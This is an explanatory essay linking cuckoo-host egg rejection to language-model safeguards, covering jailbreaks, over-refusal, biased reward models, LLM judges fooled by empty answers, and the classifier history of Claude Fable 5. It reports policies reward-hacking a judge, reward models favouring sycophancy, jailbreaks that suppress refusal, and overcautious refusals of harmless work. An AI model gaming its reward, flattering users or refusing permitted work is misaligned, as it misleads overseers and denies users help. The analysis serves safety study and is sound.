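A model represents a request as harmful if a probe can detect the harmfulness from the model's activations. This doesn't mean the model weighed the harm and decided to go ahead. The information exists at one point in the network but has too little effect on the later computation that produces the answer.

Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.975 when the attack made Qwen2.5-1.5B comply, and 0.966 when the model refused them without an attack. Harmless requests scored 0.055. Part of this result is guaranteed, because the attack changes only the answer and the model processes text in order, so the answer can't affect the activations for the request. A more informative test used a weaker version of the attack, which left 41 of 70 requests refused. Requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused (an AUROC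 of 0.63 to 0.72). So the refusal decision uses the harm signal, but a strong enough attack outweighs it.

Attacks that reword a request can weaken the model's internal representation of harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks did this in most of the models it tested. But the kinds of jailbreak that weakened the representation most were not the most successful, so this effect can't fully explain why jailbreaks work. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the representation of harm remained strong.

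*HARC* (2026) proposes training that ties the two signals together in the request and in the answer. Its tests on a Llama model suggest that both places matter. Tying the signals only in the request cut the success rates of two kinds of attack to 8 and 1 per cent, but left the rate for a third, CodeAttack, at 27 per cent. Tying them only in the answer lowered CodeAttack's rate to 22 per cent.

Reading the harm signal directly would avoid the faulty connection, but the signal is also a cue. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when they were phrased like its training examples, but only 0.49 when they came from another collection. Training the probe on more varied examples helped it catch more of these, but it also flagged 64 per cent of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 12 per cent.

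### Refusals of harmless requests

If a model refuses requests because of a cue that merely accompanies harm, it is likely to accept harmful requests that lack the cue and refuse harmless ones that have it. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore evidence about the weakness that jailbreaks exploit.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced over-refusal to the wording of the training examples. The researchers removed only the harmful part from the harmful requests used in safety training, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about getting documents from it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6 per cent of these harmless versions before safety training and 71 per cent afterwards, even though harmless examples had 80 per cent of the weight in training. When the researchers reworded the requests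 to be much less like the originals, the rate fell to 45 per cent. The model had evidently learned to refuse requests because of phrasing and topics they shared with the harmful ones, as well as because of harm.

The researchers then replaced the harmless training examples, about 22,000 general instructions, with 248 that resembled the harmful requests. Refusals of ordinary school mathematics problems fell from 96 to 1 per cent. The change also made the model less safe, raising the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 1.4 to 8 per cent. The drop in refusals came from training on requests that looked harmful but were not, much as a few levels with a moved coin improved the agents in CoinRun.

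A single word can change whether a model refuses a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an irrelevant word associated with harm to requests that eight open models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, refused more often even where it could reliably identify the added word as out of place when asked in a separate chat. The researchers also replaced one influential word with a synonym in harmless requests that the models had refused. This reduced refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

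They then measured how far each of 71,583 words shifted Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards refusal, and built similar tables for the other models. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime caused the largest shifts. Replacing the word in a request that caused the largest shift with the synonym that caused the smallest made all eight models answer more often, whether the request was harmless or harmful. The models' reliance on individual words therefore contributed both to refusing harmless requests and to answering harmful ones.

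Refusal depends only partly on wording, however. Kwon varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately and found that both affected refusal, but harm had the larger effect. A model seems to combine several cues with different weights, so an alarming word matters most when the other cues leave the decision close. Removing the influence of words would make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests and less likely to answer harmful ones. Making the model more or less willing to refuse in general, as Joad and colleagues did, reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other.

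### What reward models favour

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It scores each answer, and training fits the scores to these choices with the same formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels record which answer won but not why. If better answers tend to show confidence or agreement, a reward model can therefore come to favour those features, just as it can come to favour length. The same paper describes a reward model fitted to the choices of an AI that was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The reward model learned to reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, even though those principles discourage it.

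In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured such biases in five reward models, including the one that led a standard benchmark. To test for length bias, they compared the models' scores for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, a short correct answer and a long correct one. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

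All five models preferred confident answers. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user. The researchers took questions on which a reward model had picked the right answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

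Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by finding the corresponding direction in a reward model's activations and removing that direction, much as Arditi and colleagues had done with refusal. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The method also reduced the bias against uncertainty, and average accuracy on a general benchmark, originally 70.1 per cent, stayed at 69.3 or above. But the method could not remove the preference for agreement without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is partly a good cue, because users are often right, and the models did not represent justified and unjustified agreement separately enough for the method to remove only the unjustified kind.

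### Judges that accept empty answers

For questions with a known answer, developers can instead ask a language model to compare each response with a reference solution and reply yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in a training run that collapsed. The model being trained stopped solving problems, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote stock phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge marked them correct.

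The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge wrongly accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
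| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the judge after the researchers repaired it by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to an existing set of 160,000 training examples. The repaired judge agreed with human markers about as well as before. Most of the improvement in the average came from the original examples, but the added sentences improved the worst case, which is the one that a model in training will find.

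The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response. An experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B the response and the reference solution but not the question, its error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. On more general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so there must be another cause. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average error rate from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

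### The model in training as the adversary

In that training run, the policy (the model being trained) produced some empty answers by chance. The judge rewarded them, and training made them more likely. Selection produced this exploit without anyone planning an attack, as it does in cuckoos.

Small errors in a reward can have large effects under such selection. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. For each answer, the ideal result of this training is

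probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the confident one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.02, the confident answer ends up e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the hesitant one. A benchmark that checks only which answer scores higher would count one mistake, whether the difference was 0.1 or 0.001.

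Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a policy can move from one bias to another. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

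They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The three cases can look identical on that set and differ only on the answers the policy later produces. A developer therefore has to optimise against the repaired reward and then check the new answers for several biases at once. The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

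Conditions for exploiting the judge are unusually favorable during training. The policy writes every answer the judge scores, receives each score, and can make a huge number of attempts at the developer's expense. Withholding scores or limiting attempts would hinder a human attacker, but here it would also hinder training. Developers can still stop training early or raise β to keep the policy closer to its starting point.

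An optimiser without intent is easier to deal with in other ways. It does not hold back its exploits until testing ends, so they tend to show up during training, as the collapse to 30 tokens did. It also reinforces only what it happens to produce, so it can miss a weakness that a person would think of. But this same limit leaves weaknesses that attackers can use. The policies that Qi and colleagues studied could get their safety reward with a few words of refusal, and because they almost never began a harmful answer in training, they never learned to stop partway through one. A human attacker who supplies the start of a harmful answer exploits a proxy that the policy had already used to get its reward.

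## Where to set the bar for rejection

A system that judges by cues has to trade false positives against false negatives. Its acceptance threshold, the degree of suspicion above which it rejects an egg, a request or an instruction, sets the balance between them. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common parasites or attackers are.

### Deriving the threshold

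Suppose a bird finds a slightly odd egg in its nest. Let p be the probability, given everything the bird can see, that a cuckoo laid it. Let B be the loss from accepting a parasite and C the loss from rejecting something genuine. Accepting then loses p × B on average, and rejecting loses (1 − p) × C. The bird does better to reject when the first amount is larger, which is when

p / (1 − p) > C / B

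The left side is the odds of parasitism. Rejecting an egg can be the right choice even when it probably isn't a cuckoo's. If C is an eighth of B, for example, the bird should reject once the odds pass 1 to 8, a probability of about 11 per cent.

How odd the egg must look to reach those odds depends on how common cuckoos are:

odds after looking = odds before looking × (chance of seeing this if a cuckoo has laid / chance of seeing it if not)

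Suppose a host loses B = 4 chicks by accepting a cuckoo's egg and an average of C = 0.5 of a chick by rejecting when no cuckoo has laid. Rejecting is better when the odds of parasitism exceed C/B, or 1 to 8. If cuckoos parasitise 5 per cent of nests, the odds before the host looks at the eggs are 1 to 19, so the evidence must favour parasitism by more than 19/8, or about 2.4 to 1.

Suppose that 60 per cent of parasitised clutches contain an egg that looks odd to the host, and so do 5 per cent of other clutches. A parasitised clutch is then 12 times as likely as any other to contain an odd egg. Accepting the egg would lose 1.5 chicks on average and rejecting it 0.3, so the host should reject it. If cuckoos evolve better copies, and only 10 per cent of parasitised clutches look odd, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. Accepting an odd egg now loses 0.38 of a chick on average and rejecting it 0.45, so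 the host should accept every egg. A bird that raises a cuckoo from a well-matched egg may therefore be following the best rule available. If cuckoos parasitised 10 per cent of nests, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 would justify rejection, and the host should go back to rejecting odd eggs.

The biologist Hudson Reeve set out the general idea in a 1989 model of how much another individual must differ from an animal's kin or group before the animal should reject it.

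### What mistakes cost a reed warbler

Croston and Hauber's study of American robins, *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* (2015), distinguishes recognition errors, in which a host misidentifies an egg, from rejection costs, the damage a host does to its own eggs while getting rid of a foreign one. Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik estimated both for reed warblers in 1996, and Davies gives their calculation in full.

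When a warbler tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo's egg, it picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time. The cuckoo's egg then stays and the warbler raises nothing. In the other 70 per cent of cases, it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5 of its three. Rejecting therefore leaves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. The researchers assumed that, in a nest without a cuckoo's egg, a warbler inclined to reject would make a mistake equally often and would lose 1.2 of its four eggs each time.

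| Eggs left to the warbler | No cuckoo's egg in the nest | Cuckoo's egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 4 | 0 |
| Rejects | 3.6 | 1.75 |

B is therefore 1.75 and not 4, because it can only count what rejection would have saved. C is 0.4. The warbler should reject when the odds of parasitism exceed 0.4/1.75 = 0.23, which is a parasitism rate of 19 per cent. (Davies rounds 3.64 down to 3.6. Without the rounding, the rate would be 17 per cent.)

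Parasitism at the researchers' fenland sites was 22 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, and across Britain it was 6 per cent. At the British rate, a warbler that always rejected would lose more than three times as much as one that always accepted. This fits the warblers' behaviour, since they accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs and 81 per cent of real cuckoo eggs.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 30 per cent error rate in nests without a cuckoo's egg, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. If warblers made that mistake only 10 per cent of the time, C would fall to 0.12 and the break-even rate to about 6 per cent, right at the British average. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* instead starts with a given parasitism rate and calculates how often an unparasitised warbler would have to make mistakes for accepting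 and rejecting to be equally beneficial. It also explains that errors are hard to avoid because a warbler's own eggs vary within a clutch.

### Warblers that adjust to the risk

The formula implies that a host should change its behaviour when it learns more about the risk, even if the egg looks the same. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, warblers rejected well-matched eggs 56 per cent of the time. If 6 per cent of nests are parasitised, rejection is worthwhile once a cuckoo is only about 3.6 times as likely to be seen at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one. Davies notes that every warbler should have rejected the egg if a cuckoo at the nest always meant parasitism. But cuckoos sometimes visit just to inspect, and nobody knows how warblers estimate the risk.

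Timing alone can show that an egg is foreign. Warblers rejected every well-matched egg that researchers put in their nests before laying began, when no egg there could have been their own.

Warblers also respond to slower changes in parasitism. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected model eggs that matched their own badly fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies reports that rejection fell too fast for genetic change to be the cause, so individual warblers were probably adjusting. Warblers also reject less in places without cuckoos than in parasitised populations nearby, and they reject less later in the season, as parasitism declines.

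The direction of these changes fits the formula, but the size of the change at Wicken Fen is harder to explain. A badly matched egg should be strong evidence of parasitism at any parasitism rate. If such an egg were 100 times as likely in a parasitised nest as in an unparasitised one, the odds of parasitism would be about 2 to 1 even if only 2 per cent of nests were parasitised, far above the 0.23 at which rejection becomes worthwhile. Either the eggs look less distinctive to warblers than to people, or warblers that rarely meet cuckoos stop checking their eggs closely. Checking could itself have a downside, which the formula leaves out.

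### Tits that cover their eggs and blackbirds that hesitate

Rejection can change without the threshold moving. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, Ye and Yang (2026) studied a small, hole-nesting bird in south-western China. They swapped one of the tit's spotted eggs for a plain white egg from another species. In 16 nests where they did this during laying, the tits accepted every foreign egg until the clutch was complete, then rejected 15 of the 16. In 13 nests where they waited until incubation, the tits rejected 12.

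Cuckoos mostly lay while their hosts are laying, so a host that responded to the risk would reject more eggs at that stage than later. The tits rejected fewer, and the researchers' explanation is that they couldn't see the eggs. A female covers her clutch with moss and other nest material until she starts to incubate, probably to hide it from predators. Once the eggs are uncovered she has more evidence to go on, so she could reject more of them without any change in how much evidence she requires. The experiment did not test this by uncovering the eggs early, but the explanation would account for why the date in the season made no difference.

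No cuckoo has been recorded parasitising this species, so its near-total rejection is surprising. Ye and Yang think the defence is left over from past parasitism. Under the formula, such a defence could persist for a long time if mistakes were rare. A plain white egg is easy to tell from a spotted one, so C would be close to zero and the habit would do the tits almost no harm.

A host may also recognise a foreign egg and keep it. Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2017), in *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species*, filmed female blackbirds at 85 nests with an added egg and 21 without one. Females touched the eggs with their beaks much more often when the added egg was a bad match for their own. The researchers counted an egg as recognised if the female touched the eggs more than 95 per cent of females with undisturbed clutches did. By this test, females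 recognised but kept 20 per cent of the added eggs.

Egg size affected ejection but not touching. Of the eggs that the blackbirds ejected, sparrow-sized ones were gone after about 13 hours on average and blackbird-sized ones after 54. Blackbirds lift eggs out with the beak, and they ejected only one of the badly matched quail-sized eggs. So a host that keeps a foreign egg may have noticed it, just as a language model that obeys an injected command may have recognised the risk.

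### Rare misuse with very large losses

For a safety classifier, B is the harm from answering a dangerous request and C is the loss from blocking a harmless one. Misuse is rare, which is a reason to block less, but B can be large enough to outweigh that. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt at serious misuse. If B is 10,000 times C, the classifier should block a request only when the evidence favours misuse by more than 10 to 1. If B is a million times C, it should block unless the evidence favours innocence by more than 10 to 1.

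Such a policy blocks many innocent people. If 100 out of 10 million requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 99 per cent of harmful requests and blocked 1 per cent of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand would be harmful, but the policy would still be worthwhile if B were more than about 1,000 times C.

Developers can change C as well as the threshold. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, an older and less capable Claude model answers it, which Anthropic argues is a far better experience than an outright refusal. A smaller C justifies a stricter threshold. But in cybersecurity, C can include harm as well as annoyance. A company that can't get help finding a flaw in its own software may leave the flaw open to attackers, which is the kind of harm the classifier is there to prevent.

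B depends on what an attacker could do anyway. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and one of its four measures is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same output today would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

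The formula also assumes the base rate is known. A warbler can see cuckoos near its nest, and selection has acted on its ancestors' mistakes, but a developer sees only the misuse it catches and has to guess how much it misses. If its estimate of the misuse rate is ten times too low, it will require evidence ten times stronger than it should. An average rate also hides differences between users. If misuse among verified biologists were one request in 10 million, the classifier in the stricter example could answer them unless the evidence favoured misuse by 10 to 1. Such differences are the argument for trusted-access programmes, which relax the safeguards for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk security work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, which the wording of a request can't establish.

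Finally, the formula treats each request as a separate case. A cuckoo usually lays one egg in a nest, but an attacker can try many times. If a classifier misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The miss rate in a test of single requests can therefore badly understate the risk from one determined person.

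### Stricter thresholds and better discrimination

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A system can reduce one without increasing the other by improving its discrimination, which is its ability to tell genuine cases from harmful ones. Hosts can do this by evolving eggs that are easier to tell from a cuckoo's.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score and blocks anything above 1. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve around 0 and those for harmful ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer wants far fewer false positives, and can either raise the cut-off to 2 or retrain the classifier so that harmful requests average 3 and then raise the cut-off.

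| Invented classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 16% |
| Looser threshold only | 2% | 50% |
| Better discrimination, then a looser threshold | 2% | 16% |

With either change, the classifier blocks about 86 per cent fewer harmless requests, and users could not tell the two changes apart. The difference shows only in the last column, so a developer who reports only false positives has not shown whether the classifier improved.

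### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of approved organisations. Fable 5's classifiers had a wide safety margin, so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, and those flagged by its cybersecurity classifiers, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

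A safety margin can offset some jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that lowers the scores of harmful requests by 1. In the invented example, harmful requests would then average 1, and half would get through. With the cut-off at 0 instead of 1, only 16 per cent would get through, the same share as before the attack with the cut-off at 1. But the classifier would also block half of all harmless requests.

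In Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. One partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

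According to Anthropic, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Most users never ask about software vulnerabilities or viruses, so this average is a poor measure of the effect on those who do. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

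Goldman mainly discusses another safeguard, which limited help with building advanced AI models. Fable 5 gave weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but AI researchers objected strongly, and within a day the company promised to make the limit visible. The developer Simon Willison reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

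Withholding feedback hinders attackers, but a user who gets a weak answer without knowing why won't know to take the question elsewhere. A hidden false positive therefore does more harm than a visible one, and Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

### The June bypass

Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it had no cue to separate permitted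 users from forbidden ones and could obey the order only by suspending access for everyone.

The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. *Fable's Return and Fallout* connects the June 30 decision to new safeguards against the weakness that Amazon had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

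Anthropic retrained the classifier, but the result looks mostly like a stricter threshold for requests that resemble the reported technique. Misses fell and false positives rose, as they would if Anthropic had only moved the threshold. The retraining may also have made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic could test this by setting the old classifier strictly enough to block the technique as often as the new one does, then comparing how many harmless requests each blocks. It has published no such comparison. The 99 per cent figure also covers only one technique, which attackers can change.

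Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In its view, the technique unlocked only routine defensive work within the safety margin, and the dangerous capabilities beyond that margin stayed blocked. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

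Critics can accept all of this and still object to fixing such jailbreaks. Luta Security, a security consultancy, argues that the fixes slow down defenders, whose work now triggers the safeguards and goes to a weaker model, while attackers face no such restriction. If the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, blocking it prevented little harm and kept defenders from using the stronger model for that work. Under Anthropic's own draft scale, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new counts only as informational.

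The best argument for the new classifier is that its margin protects against future attacks. A technique that gets a model to do harmless work today might get it to do something worse after a little refinement, and a developer that doesn't block it gives attackers a place to start. How much this protection matters depends on how often attackers turn minor jailbreaks into serious ones, and neither side gives a figure for that.

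Another complaint is that the classifier mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. it-daily's *False Positives* collects developers' reports that Fable 5 switched to the older model during ordinary programming, such as when asked to find unused lines of code. Files or requests containing everyday programming terms like "unsafe" or "hook" seemed to trigger the switch. These are anecdotes, but they suggest the same reliance on alarming words that Zhang and colleagues found in open models. A classifier with this weakness would annoy programmers at any threshold strict enough to be useful.

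### The August revision for biology

The biology safeguards had been broader still, blocking almost all biology requests at launch. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revision that cut biology fallbacks, where an older model answers instead, by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

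Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

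This revision probably combined a looser threshold with better discrimination. Anthropic says that it moved the boundary to allow more requests, and that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from those useful for both good and harm. Detailed rules about harmless uses would plausibly help with that distinction. But the launch version had blocked nearly the whole subject, so some of the 85 per cent must come from no longer blocking so much of it.

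Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. As in the invented example, false positives could fall by about 85 per cent while misses stayed the same or tripled. The figure for fallbacks therefore shows that ordinary users are better off, but not how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

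### The November pause on releases

In the August announcement, Anthropic defended launching Fable 5 with a very broad classifier. The alternative, holding the model back until the safeguards were better, would have delayed its benefits by weeks or months. By November, the company had chosen to hold back later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

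News reports partly confused the pause on releases with a six-week delay to training the next model. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release, and the title *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions only a release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly refers to training. The pause on releases has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers are good enough.

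Pausing releases gives Anthropic time to work on discrimination before it has to choose a threshold. Under the formula, a company might prefer to pause as its models become more capable, because B grows with what a model can do. A classifier that discriminates no better than before then has to block more and more harmless requests, and at some point what remains of the model may not be worth releasing. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, but in the quoted passage he did not say whether they missed too many harmful requests or could catch them only by blocking too many harmless ones.

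## Making the genuine thing harder to copy

A host can get better at spotting foreign eggs by noticing smaller differences between eggs, or by laying eggs that are harder to copy. Some hosts have evolved egg signatures, markings that differ between females of the same species, so each female can tell her own eggs from a copy. A parasite's egg that matches one female's clutch will therefore usually fail in another female's nest.

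This defence has three requirements. Females must lay eggs that look different from one another's, or one good copy would fool them all. Each female's eggs must look alike, or she will throw out some of her own. The parasite must be unable to read the signature and adjust its copy in time. A cuckoo about to lay can't recolour her egg to match the host's clutch. The young bronze-cuckoos that changed their begging calls in a new host's nest had several days to do so.

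Variety can defeat even a parasite that copies a species perfectly. Suppose eggs differ in one trait, such as the darkness of their spots. Within a clutch the trait has a standard deviation of 1, and a female rejects any egg more than 2 units from her own average, which costs her about 5 per cent of her own eggs. If all females have the same average and the parasites match it, she accepts 95 per cent of their eggs. Now let the averages vary between females with a standard deviation of 5, and let the parasites vary in exactly the same way. The difference between a random parasite's egg and a random female's average then has a standard deviation of

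√(5² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 7.1

and only 22 per cent of the parasites' eggs fall within her 2 units. With three independent traits of this kind, she can relax the limit on each to 2.4 units, still lose only 5 per cent of her own eggs, and accept less than 2 per cent of the parasites'.

### Fine judges and variable eggs

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three warbler species in southern Zambia. The cuckoo finch, a brood parasite, tried to parasitise more than 19 per cent of tawny-flanked prinia nests there and more than 8 per cent of red-faced cisticola nests. Nobody had recorded it parasitising the third species, the rattling cisticola, at that site.

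The researchers measured the colour and markings of the eggs, modelled how they would look to a bird, and combined ten measurements into a single distance between any two eggs. They swapped one egg in each of 221 nests for one from another female of the same species, and counted the new egg as accepted if it was still there after three days. They used the results to estimate how often each host would reject real cuckoo finch eggs laid at random.

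| Host | Average distance between females' eggs | Distance at which rejection began | Predicted rejection of real parasite eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | no parasite at this site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

The third column gives the distance below which a quarter of the rejected eggs fell, so a lower figure means finer judgement. Prinias had the most variable eggs and the crudest judgement, red-faced cisticolas had the least variable eggs and the finest judgement, and the two did about equally well. The parasite eggs in the cisticolas' nests were also closer copies, at an average distance of 0.47 from a host's egg compared with 0.63 for the prinias. That makes sense if hosts with finer judgement select for closer copies. But three species are too few to establish a general trade-off between variable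 eggs and fine judgement, and the researchers had only seven real parasite eggs from cisticola nests.

The averages are similar, but the risk is spread differently. A cuckoo finch egg in a prinia nest had anywhere from a 5 per cent to a nearly 100 per cent chance of rejection, depending on how well it matched the host's eggs. In cisticola nests the chance never exceeded 80 per cent, and some eggs were almost certain to be accepted. Spottiswoode and Stevens speculate that many of the cisticolas' parasites have already evolved eggs that some host females can't detect.

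In all three hosts, an egg's features were almost unrelated to one another, so an observer could infer very little about its markings from its colour. This is close to the independence assumed in the three-trait calculation, and it means a parasite can't get several features right by matching one.

Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that both defences have drawbacks, though they did not measure any. A host that judges eggs more finely is more likely to throw out a slightly odd egg of its own. When eggs vary more, some are less well camouflaged or less well protected from the sun. The eggs of village weavers, another African host, have become less varied in places where people introduced the birds without their cuckoo.

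### Drongos and near-perfect copies

The fork-tailed drongo is a harder test, because its parasite, the African cuckoo, copies its eggs so well. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched, and each female lays one type all her life. The cuckoos' eggs cover the same range. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), working in the same part of Zambia for *When perfection isn't enough*, sometimes overlooked a cuckoo's egg until it hatched.

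To measure how closely cuckoo eggs match drongo eggs, researchers used a statistical classifier to identify the species from each egg's colour and pattern. It was right for 65 per cent of cuckoo eggs and 67 per cent of drongo eggs, where guessing would give about 50. A fixed rule about what cuckoo eggs look like would therefore not help a drongo much. A similar method was more accurate for the cuckoo finch and the prinia, with 87 and 73 per cent of their eggs identified correctly.

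The researchers then replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's egg, usually choosing a close match to make the decision difficult. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. No single feature predicted rejection as well as the overall difference in pattern between the foreign egg and the female's own, so drongos probably recognized foreign eggs by different features in different nests.

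Using this relationship, they simulated 1,000 cases of a random cuckoo laying in a random drongo's nest, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 per cent of the cuckoo eggs. If every drongo had laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rate would have been 35.9 per cent. This large difference isolates the effect of variety in the eggs, because the comparison keeps the drongos' judgement fixed. However, drongos that all laid the same egg might evolve to judge more finely. The exact figures are also uncertain, since the simulation drew on only 28 cuckoo eggs.

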